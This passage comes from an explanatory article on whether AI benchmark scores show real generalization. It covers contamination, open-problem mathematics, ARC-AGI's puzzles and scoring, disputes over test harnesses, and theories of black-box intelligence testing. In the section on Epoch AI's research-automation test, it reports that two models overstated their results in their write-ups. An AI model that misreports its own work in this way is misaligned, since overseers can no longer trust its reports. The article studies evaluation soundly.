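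OpenAI also found that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. A model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score about 70%. To reach 80.3%, a model would have to pass at least a third of the broken tasks, either because their tests are too lenient or because it somehow produced what those tests happen to check.

### Problems with no answer to leak

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.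 The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect the points of a network. It settled a question open for decades, and they credited the main ideas to OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed that month.

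Lists of open problems can be out of date. In 2025, GPT-5 seemed to have solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but older papers already contained solutions. Overlooked solutions might explain a few of the more obscure results, but they can't explain the Riemann hypothesis.

These results also count against Landgrebe and Smith's broader argument. They think machines can never have general intelligence, and predict that models will fail when a test contains material absent from their training data. A proof that nobody had written before is absent from that data. They could reply that the models had trained on a lot of other mathematics, but mathematicians have also studied a lot of other mathematics.

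Epoch AI has turned this idea into a benchmark called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Mathematicians contribute unsolved problems and write programs to check proposed solutions. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmark work, points out that a score on such problems matters in itself, because mathematicians want the answers. The method works only for problems whose solutions a program can verify, a constraint Burnham calls somewhat unnatural.

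The solutions to open problems show that some current models can do far more mathematics than leaked answers would explain. They don't show that any particular score is free of contamination, because the model behind OpenAI's manuscripts is unreleased, and a model that can prove new theorems may still have seen an older benchmark's items in training. They are also weak evidence about work outside mathematics and theoretical computer science, because models have been trained extensively in mathematics and proofs are unusually easy to check.

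### Hacking without the hacking data

A result from Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, suggests that skills can carry over to a task that developers have avoided training on. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of K3.1 Pro because anyone can download the model and might misuse it. Constantin reports the scores on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

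| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The score rose by 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro with the material included and by 47.7 points, or 83% as much, without it. If direct practice had been the main reason for the improvement, most of the gain should have disappeared.

The cuts probably didn't remove everything K3.1 Pro had learned about hacking. The model started from K3, so it kept what K3 had learned in pretraining, which may include a lot about software flaws. But K3 scored only 33.3% with that knowledge, so the later training must have added something. General programming practice is a plausible source, since finding and fixing bugs also teaches how programs go wrong.

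The result therefore shows that an ability can carry over from one kind of programming work to another. That is more than shallow generalization, but hacking and debugging are closely related, and Moonshot's training covered hundreds of areas. Burnham raises the same problem about models in general. They have improved at many tasks that no public benchmark covers, but outsiders can't tell how much of this comes from generalization and how much from developers training them on more kinds of task.

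### A training method the models had not seen

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested models on a more open-ended problem by asking them to invent an AI training method as good as one people had recently developed. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the human method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

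This looks like what we would expect if models did well only on familiar problems, but most researchers with the same budget would presumably have failed to find the human method too. It was a recent advance in a field where thousands of people look for such advances. Similarly, OpenAI's model made no progress on about nine in ten of the open mathematics problems it tried, but few people would take that as a sign that its successes came from memory.

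The two results also involve different models and different kinds of work. In mathematics, the problem is precisely stated and a proof is either right or wrong. To invent a training method, a model has to choose which ideas to try, spend resources on each experiment, and judge from noisy results whether an idea will work at a larger scale. Epoch's test is evidence that these two models were poor at that kind of research, but it has little bearing on whether their mathematics or programming scores are genuine.

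Epoch also tested two newer models, which did better but didn't fully solve the task. Their training data included information about the human method, so their results can't show whether they were better than earlier models at inventing such a method.

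## What happened to the ARC-AGI tests?

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence) to measure how well a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows. He released the first version in 2019 with his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests and a yearly competition.

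Each ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule, and none requires language or specialist knowledge, so memorised answers should be of little use. If benchmark-like training data can undermine these tests, it can probably undermine most others.

### The grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles on coloured grids. As Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025*, each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, usually three, and a single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid, with two attempts. Language models receive the grids as digits, one for each colour. An easy puzzle might look like this:

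```
Example 1    3 0 0 6        3 3 6 6
             0 0 0 0   →    0 0 0 0

Example 2    0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
             2 0 0 8   →    2 2 8 8

Test         0 4 0 0 1 0
             7 0 0 0 0 2   →    ?
```

(Two colours in the same row spread towards each other until they meet, so the answer is 0 4 4 1 1 0 above 7 7 7 2 2 2.)

The puzzles assume only what children typically know by age four, such as that objects hold together. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, is harder. Its puzzles take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1, but each one was solved by at least two members of the public.

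To prevent leaks, the organisers keep two sets of 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles unpublished. They test closed models on the "semi-private" set, which means sending the puzzles to the developers' servers, with some risk of a leak. They use the fully private set for the final competition scores.

### How scores rose

Progress was slow at first. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. Larger language models alone didn't help much. The next big gains came from systems that used more computation during the test. The best method in the 2024 competition scored 53.5% by training a model further on each new puzzle's examples before it answered. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that in December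 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which Chollet had released for that purpose.

Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% after training heavily on synthetic puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%, and that a program that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers raised that model's score from 31% to 54%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was scoring above 90% on both versions of the test, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in that year's competition passed 85% on the fully private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with a top score of 91.25%.

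### The colour code in Gemini's reasoning

By then the organisers already doubted what these scores meant. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, they noticed the phrases "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" in its written reasoning. In ARC puzzles, 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta, but the prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Someone who knew the ten colours but not their numbers would have a 1 in 90 chance of guessing both correctly.

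ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, and that models were now overfitting to both versions of the test, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell." The ARC-AGI-3 paper explains that a developer could cause this overfitting deliberately by training a model on millions of generated puzzles that resemble ARC's. Little in the private set would then be new to the model, because the private puzzles are so similar to the public ones.

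The colour code is good evidence that Gemini had encountered ARC material in training and recognised the format, but not that it had seen any private puzzles or that Google had generated lookalikes. The model could have learned the code from public discussions of ARC or from software that displays the puzzles, and knowing that 3 is green doesn't help solve them. Chollet and colleagues believe that exposure to ARC data raises scores, but they can't say by how much. They also credit reasoning models with a real ability to adapt to tasks some way from their training data.

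A new kind of test could show how much of the skill carried over. GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on the grid puzzles but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, roughly as expected if practice on grids had produced shallow generalization. However, ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration and a good memory, and OpenAI attributed part of the low score to the test software.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, then presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In a game called cd82, one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player has to work out that the goal is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

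The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make every game different from existing video games and from each other. As a rough check, they treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both with less than half the code of two separate programs.

Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are split evenly between a semi-private set for testing closed models and a fully private set for the competition. The organisers had concluded that keeping the test items secret wasn't enough if they resembled the public ones, so they made the private games harder and designed them to share few mechanics with the public ones. Practice on imitations of the public games should therefore help less than it did with the grid puzzles.

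About ten people tried each game, and the organisers kept only games that at least two of them completed. They describe the result as "100% solvable by humans", which is easy to misread as a 100% success rate. People completed 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the public games, which are the easier ones, according to data from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. All ten players of one public game finished it, but only 2 of 12 finished another, sp80.

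### How the score counts moves

ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs in an unfamiliar game compared with people playing it for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ moves and the model takes $a$ moves, then

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Suppose the human baseline is 10 moves. A model that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores $(10/20)^2 = 25\%$, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. Squaring the ratio penalises blind trial and error. To save money, the organisers stop a model once it has used five times the human baseline on a level, by which point it could earn at most 4%.

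Only moves in the game count. A model can reason at any length or write a program to plan its route without losing points, so the score measures how much experience of a game the model needs, not how much computation.

Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model can't score more than the combined weight of the levels it completes, so it can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, if it completes only the first four.

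A model that beats the human baseline earns extra credit up to a cap, but the paper gives two values for the cap. The text gives a maximum level score of 115%, while the formula limits the ratio $h/a$ to 1.15 and then squares it, which gives 132%. The correct value is probably 115%, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* says a level can earn "at most 1.15", and Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, also applies the cap after squaring.

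The difference can matter because extra credit on one level makes up for a poor result on another. Suppose a model earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game but takes twice the human number of moves on the last. With a cap of 115%, its score for the game is

$$\frac{10 \times 1.15 + 5 \times 0.25}{15} = 85\%$$

With a cap of 132%, it would be 96.5%. No game score can exceed 100%, so the cap doesn't affect a model that plays every level well.

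### Who counts as the human baseline?

The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the first-time players who completed it. If an even number of players completed it, the baseline is the higher of the middle two counts. The organisers originally used the second-best player's count, but found that a lucky early choice could affect the baseline too much. This change and the introduction of extra credit together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

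momom2, a forum commenter, objects that the baseline ignores everyone who failed. On the last level of sp80, for instance, it comes from the only two players who got that far. A model that matches the baseline on a hard level is keeping up with the better players, not with a typical person.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. So the early models were not quite as far behind ordinary people as comparing 1% with 100% suggests, and a model that scores close to 100% is well above the average person at these games.

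### Harnesses built for particular games

Before the launch, the organisers tested whether specialised software, called a harness, could raise a model's score. They hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a version of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

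The organisers concluded that models could understand the format, since one of them could nearly master a game with the right strategy. They also concluded that success with specialised harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games, but this goes a little too far. The harness seems to have helped with TR87, which wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked with. It is safer to conclude that the benefits of such harnesses are unpredictable.

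For this reason, the official leaderboard excludes systems built for ARC-AGI-3, as well as all scores on the public games. To show how little those scores mean, the organisers released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

Later results support the decision to exclude public scores. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's software raised Claude models to 99% on the public games. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent, could complete every public level in fewer moves than people. He warns that OpenAI released the model after the games came out, so his result doesn't show how the model would do on unseen games. Banwait's agent completed 143 of the 183 public levels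 but scored only 16.53 on the competition's hidden games. The hidden games are harder and more numerous, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain all of the drop.

### From under 1% to 100%

The official scores rose more than a hundredfold in eight months.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Developer's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
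| Claude Opus 5 | by September | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | – |

The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 come from Faisal. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) earlier gave 79% for Fable 5.2.

The early models often noticed what a move did without working out what it was for. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from the two models, which scored below 0.5%. In the bucket game, Opus 4.7 learned which key rotated the bucket and which one dipped it, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern. The models also kept mistaking the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves testing the wrong rules. In another game, Opus won the first level with a mistaken theory about clicking,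 then got stuck on the second because the theory no longer worked.

GPT-6 Astra played very differently. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. With OpenAI's harness, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. They had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

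People still cost far less. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The organisers paid human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### The harness dispute

Astra's two September scores come from the same model playing the same games. The difference is in what the software lets the model remember.

In July, OpenAI had complained that the official harness was lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise long conversations instead of deleting the oldest parts. With those two settings turned on, Sol's score on the public games rose from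 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize's answer is that the standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and all the information it needs. The model can write notes to itself, but it has to decide what is worth keeping. The organisers think a truly general system should be able to win under these conditions. A shared interface also makes it easier to compare models from different developers. (It has changed at least once, as ARC Prize has since revised the prompt to invite models explicitly to carry notes forward, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.)

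For comparisons with people, OpenAI has the better argument, because human testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next. OpenAI's settings also aren't specific to these games, unlike a harness with built-in strategies for them. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, far above its best score in the standard one. This suggests that the model's main problem in the standard harness was keeping track of what it had learned, rather than learning it.

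The standard harness remains useful for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large increase.

ARC Prize now publishes scores with both the standard harness and the developer's own. The two can differ widely for the same model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, scores 49.8% with the standard harness and 97.5% with Google's.

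### Did developers train on lookalike games?

ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-6 Astra doesn't address whether OpenAI trained the model on games like these. The official leaderboard is supposed to exclude specially prepared systems, but the organisers don't have access to the training data, so they can enforce this only for the harness.

A developer could have trained on such games. It could use the 25 public ones as templates for thousands more, and since a program can check whether a player has won, the games would work well as RL environments. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet expected a leading model to master it in about a year, depending on how heavily developers targeted it, but it took only about six months. Chollet concluded that progress was faster than he had expected, but targeted training would also explain the speed.

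Leakage is another possibility. OpenAI's earlier models had played the semi-private games through the company's servers since March, which the ARC-AGI-3 paper accepts as a small risk. The paper also thanks the data vendor Surge AI for helping brainstorm some early game ideas. Neither fact shows that any developer trained on the hidden games or imitations of them.

The ARC-AGI-3 competition shows that a system openly prepared for the test can score highly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using a downloadable model on a single graphics card. That is higher than GPT-6 Astra's score with the standard harness, though under different conditions. Frieder built the software specifically for these games, and one of the ARC-AGI-3 submissions he selected used weights trained further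 by reinforcement learning.

This kind of preparation isn't memorisation, though. Frieder's agent had never played the test games and had to discover the rules of each one by trying things and keeping notes. Its software supplied a good way to investigate games of this type. A model trained to investigate such games may or may not be as good at investigating unfamiliar office software.

TNW reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced, on the Intelligence Index, a broad set of tests from the firm Artificial Analysis. An improvement on ARC-AGI-3 with no change elsewhere would be a sign of shallow generalization. But few of the usual benchmarks require a model to explore something unfamiliar, so the index may not measure this ability.

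The text games in Learn2Play Bench are a closer comparison. Astra did much better on them than the average student, so its skill isn't confined to ARC's grids. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better than Astra on these games, though in a different harness. On ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, Opus 5 scored less than half as much as Astra. Astra's lead on ARC-AGI-3 therefore probably exaggerates how much better it is than Opus 5 at learning unfamiliar games.

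According to The Decoder, however, the organisers attributed Opus 5's lead at the time to better reasoning, which let it explore and plan more independently. Their replays support this account of how the model played, but they can't show what kind of training produced the ability.

### Why the organisers don't call it general intelligence

TNW reports that OpenAI used Astra's 99.9% score to declare that the AGI era had begun. Knoop replied that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet." The organisers define AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. They had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

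Their main reason is that the games are limited. Every game takes place on a small grid with a handful of controls. The same move in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite goal that the player can reach. But in most jobs, other people react unpredictably and it may never become clear whether a decision was right. Marcus, a long-time sceptic of language models, makes a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He was impressed by Astra's notation, but he thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of failures on open-ended tasks. Days after GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, TecStudio reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) that users were complaining about the model's mistakes.

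ARC Prize treated scores below 1% as proof that AGI hadn't arrived, but doesn't accept 100% as proof that it has. These positions may look like moving the goalposts, but they are consistent, because a general intelligence should be able to learn these games, while a system that can learn them may still be unable to learn many other things. However, the low scores were weaker evidence than they seemed, since some of the failures came from a harness that discarded the models' earlier reasoning.

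Chollet has proposed a more demanding criterion for AGI, that nobody can still invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The organisers are working on ARC-AGI-4, which they hope to release in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether models can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

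## What would a black-box test of general intelligence require?

ARC Prize could record every move GPT-6 Astra made, but it had no access to the model's training data. Outside testers of any closed model have the same limitation, so they can run only a *black-box test*, which relies on a system's inputs and outputs and requires no knowledge of its training or internal workings.

Some philosophers doubt that any such test could establish intelligence, however good its design. Their best-known argument is decades older than language models.

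### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine built to pass the Turing test. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, the number of possible conversations is finite, because people can type only so much in that time. In Block's thought experiment, a huge team of programmers writes down every possible conversation in which the replies to the judge make sense, perhaps by working out what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

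When the judge types something, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin that way, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats this for every later message. The machine could handle anything the judge might say, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. If he is right, a system's outputs alone can't show whether it is intelligent.

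His other example is a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius to anyone who doesn't know how he does it.

Block thinks a machine's intelligence would be its own if engineers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems. The lookup machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers, because if it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of exactly that pun. We can draw the same distinction for models that learn from hired experts. A model displays the expert's intelligence when it reproduces an expert's answer, but it has some of its own if it has learned from such answers how to solve other problems.

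*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. On that view, a good enough tester could discover this without examining the machine's internals.

### How quickly a table runs out of room

Block knew that nobody could build his machine. He assumed that English has $10^{15}$ meaningful 20-word sentences, a figure he admitted was arbitrary. A conversation of 100 such sentences could then go in $10^{1500}$ ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. But his argument was about what the word "intelligence" means, so the machine only had to be logically possible.

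Someone testing a real system can be more practical. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how long a conversation would have to be before no physical object could store all the replies. He put the storage capacity of the universe at less than $10^{200}$ bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of things a judge might have said. The table runs out of room after $n$ characters, where

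$$2^{n} = 10^{200}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \log_2 10^{200} \approx 664$$

That is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could store $10^{1200}$ bits, five minutes would be enough.

For an actual language model, the limit is far lower. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about $1.3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and the same calculation gives 44 characters, or about nine words. So in a long conversation on any subject, a model can't be looking up a stored reply to everything the user might have said.

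A judge can try only a few of the possible conversations with a machine, and the machine might be lucky with those. Shieber proposes choosing them at random. If a machine can deal sensibly with less than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it deals sensibly with at least three-quarters of $k$ randomly chosen ones is at most $e^{-k/16}$. For 100 conversations, that is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in $10^{27}$.

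The guarantee depends on drawing the questions from the whole range and keeping them secret. If the judge asks only about subjects that the machine's makers have prepared it for, the result is what Shieber calls a "cooked demo", which looks convincing but gives no evidence of how the machine would do on other subjects.

### A short program can replace the table

Shieber's argument rules out a machine that stores every answer separately. It is much less useful for ruling out a model trained on many examples that closely resemble the test questions, because such a model can compress thousands of examples into a method.

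Ordering puzzles like the one about Ines, Otto, Mara and Paul show the difference. With eight people in the row and a list of 1,000 possible names, there are nearly $10^{24}$ ways to fill the seats, before counting the different sets of clues. Nobody could store an answer to every puzzle, but a program of a few dozen lines can try all 40,320 orders and keep the one that fits the clues. It would pass a test of any length that contained only these puzzles.

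A judge in the Turing test could expose this program by asking it about gardening. The test that Shieber defends allows any question on any subject, whereas a benchmark usually sticks to one or a few kinds. Making a test longer defeats a lookup table, but only a broader test defeats a compact method for one kind of task. A published benchmark of 500 questions doesn't defeat even the lookup table, because any model can easily store 500 answers. Shieber says that he has answered only Block's argument and that some other objection to the Turing test might succeed.

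Block suggested a more realistic machine that would combine a small store of conversations with tricks like those in an early program by Joseph Weizenbaum, which imitated a psychiatrist. If the user mentioned a father, the program might reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) objects to bringing in such vaguely imagined tricks and insists that the argument must be about an exhaustive table.

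That restriction is fair in a debate about what is logically possible, but the mixed machine is more relevant to testing current models. A developer could train a model until it had good methods for a hundred popular kinds of task. A test built from those kinds couldn't show whether the model also had a general ability to work out methods for new kinds of task.

### Chollet's formula for intelligence

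Chollet tried to capture that general ability in a formula. His basic idea is that a system deserves more credit for reaching a given skill if it started with little relevant knowledge, had little practice, and had to go well beyond what the practice taught it. Roughly, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

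The full version, for a system that has to reach a set level of skill, is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\,\right]$$

The average is over all the tasks $T$ that someone wants to include. $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is how much reaching that level matters. A *curriculum* $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $P_C$ is its probability. A system that succeeds only some of the time therefore loses credit.

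The other three terms are measured against the shortest computer program that solves the task. $H(\text{Sol})$ is the length of this solution program, and $H(\text{Sol}\mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the solution program when given $x$.

*Prior knowledge*, $P$, is the share of the solution that the system already contains before training on the task:

$$P = \frac{H(\text{Sol}) - H(\text{Sol}\mid \text{system at start})}{H(\text{Sol})}$$

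*Experience*, $E$, is the sum of the relevant new information that the system receives at each step of training, again as a share of $H(\text{Sol})$. Repetition adds to $E$ only if the learner still needs it. If one learner understands after ten steps and another after a hundred, the first learner's $E$ includes only the information from its first ten steps, even if both went through all hundred.

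*Generalization difficulty*, $GD$, is the share of the solution still missing after we combine what the system started with and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training:

$$GD = \frac{H(\text{Sol}\mid \text{training solution, system at start})}{H(\text{Sol})}$$

If what worked in training also works in the test, $GD$ is zero and the task earns no credit. (Chollet's text describes $GD$ as the share that is "explained", but his formula gives the share that isn't.)

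Suppose two learners, Ada and Ben, reach the same skill on a task whose shortest solution is 100 bits long. Ada starts with 10 bits of the solution, while Ben has practised on similar tasks and starts with 60.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge, $P$ | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Experience, $E$ | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Generalization difficulty, $GD$ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| $GD/(P+E)$ | 1.0 | 0.25 |

An ordinary benchmark would give them equal scores. Chollet's formula gives Ada four times as much credit.

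### Tasks that the developer has never seen

The formula counts everything in the system at the start, including whatever its developers put there. Chollet uses the term *developer-aware generalization* for the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. He shows what goes wrong without this condition using ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its developer, Thomas Evans, could study such puzzles, work out a general method for solving them and write it into the program. Chollet thinks that in such cases the developers, rather than the machine, are solving the test.

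It makes sense to count data vendors as part of the developer. If a hired expert has studied a benchmark's sample items and written 2,000 training tasks like them, the benchmark's hidden items are no longer new in Chollet's sense, even though neither the expert nor the model has seen the hidden items.

Nobody can calculate Chollet's terms exactly, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program that performs a given task. *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) gives a version that can be computed. It represents each task's solution as a diagram of connected steps and estimates generalization difficulty from the distance between that solution and the nearest ones in the training set, so the tester must have the training set.

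### What an outsider can and can't measure

Generalization difficulty and prior knowledge both depend on what a model learned before the test, and better test questions can't change that. Suppose two models give the same output for every possible input, but one was trained on 200 million tokens of text and the other on 30 trillion. Every black-box test must give them the same result, even though the first model learned the same skills from 150,000 times less text. Therefore, no black-box test can measure sample efficiency in training.

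A black-box test can, however, measure sample efficiency on a new task, because the tester supplies the examples, counts them and watches the score change. The two models would learn equally fast during the test, and their results would correctly show this.

How much this limitation matters depends on what the earlier training taught the model. Chollet separates knowledge of the world from what he calls *meta-learning priors*, which are assumptions and strategies for turning experience into knowledge. A fair test has to control for the knowledge but not for the priors, which he says "are" intelligence. If a model trained on thousands of strange games learns how to investigate anything unfamiliar, it has become better at learning, however much data that took. If it learns only how to investigate small grid games, it has acquired a narrower skill. Chollet admits that the boundary between knowledge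 and learning strategies is fluid, but a tester can still find out how widely a strategy works by trying it on very different tasks.

A black-box test could support the claim that a model now learns a wide range of new things quickly, but not that it acquired this ability as efficiently as a person does.

### Averaging over every possible task

One way to make a test broad is to include everything. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average performance over all environments that a computer could simulate:

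$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

$V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is how well agent $\pi$ does in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count more, and one that takes 20 more bits to describe than another has about a millionth of its weight.

Unlike Chollet's formula, this measure requires information only about performance, not training. But $K$, like Chollet's $H$, cannot be calculated, and the list of environments is infinite. In *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, Pereyda and Holder (2025) describe attempts to approximate the measure by generating programs at random. One attempt used 100,000 environments. Pereyda and Holder object that most random programs have little to do with real problems, which makes scores hard to interpret, and that random generation rarely produces complex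 environments.

Random environments would also only partly protect against practice. The test environments would be new, but a developer with the same generator could produce as many others as it liked for training. Chollet objects to the aim itself, because he thinks human intelligence is specialised for the problems people face, and that comparing machines with people only makes sense for tasks people can learn.

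### Failing on the easy tasks

An average score can also hide how general a system's abilities are. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed measuring an agent's capability and generality separately. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that AI evaluation should focus on generality instead of intelligence.

Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that a system solves. Its capability is the area under this curve, and its *spread* measures how far the curve is from a clean step, where the system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it:

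$$\Psi = \int \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{\,2\!\int h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2\,}$$

Generality is $1/S$, where $S$ is the spread. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One system solves every task up to 5 and none above, so its capability is 5 and its spread is 0, which makes it as general as a system of that capability can be. Another solves half the tasks at every level, including the easiest. Its capability is also 5, but its spread is $\sqrt{50 - 25} = 5$, so it is less general.

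This measure helps detect narrow preparation. A model that has practised only certain kinds of task may solve hard tasks of those kinds but fail easy ones of other kinds, and a tester can see that pattern without knowing anything about the model's training. The measure requires a sensible scale of difficulty, such as how long people take to complete each task. It also depends on which tasks the test includes, because a system can look perfectly general if every task is an ordering puzzle.

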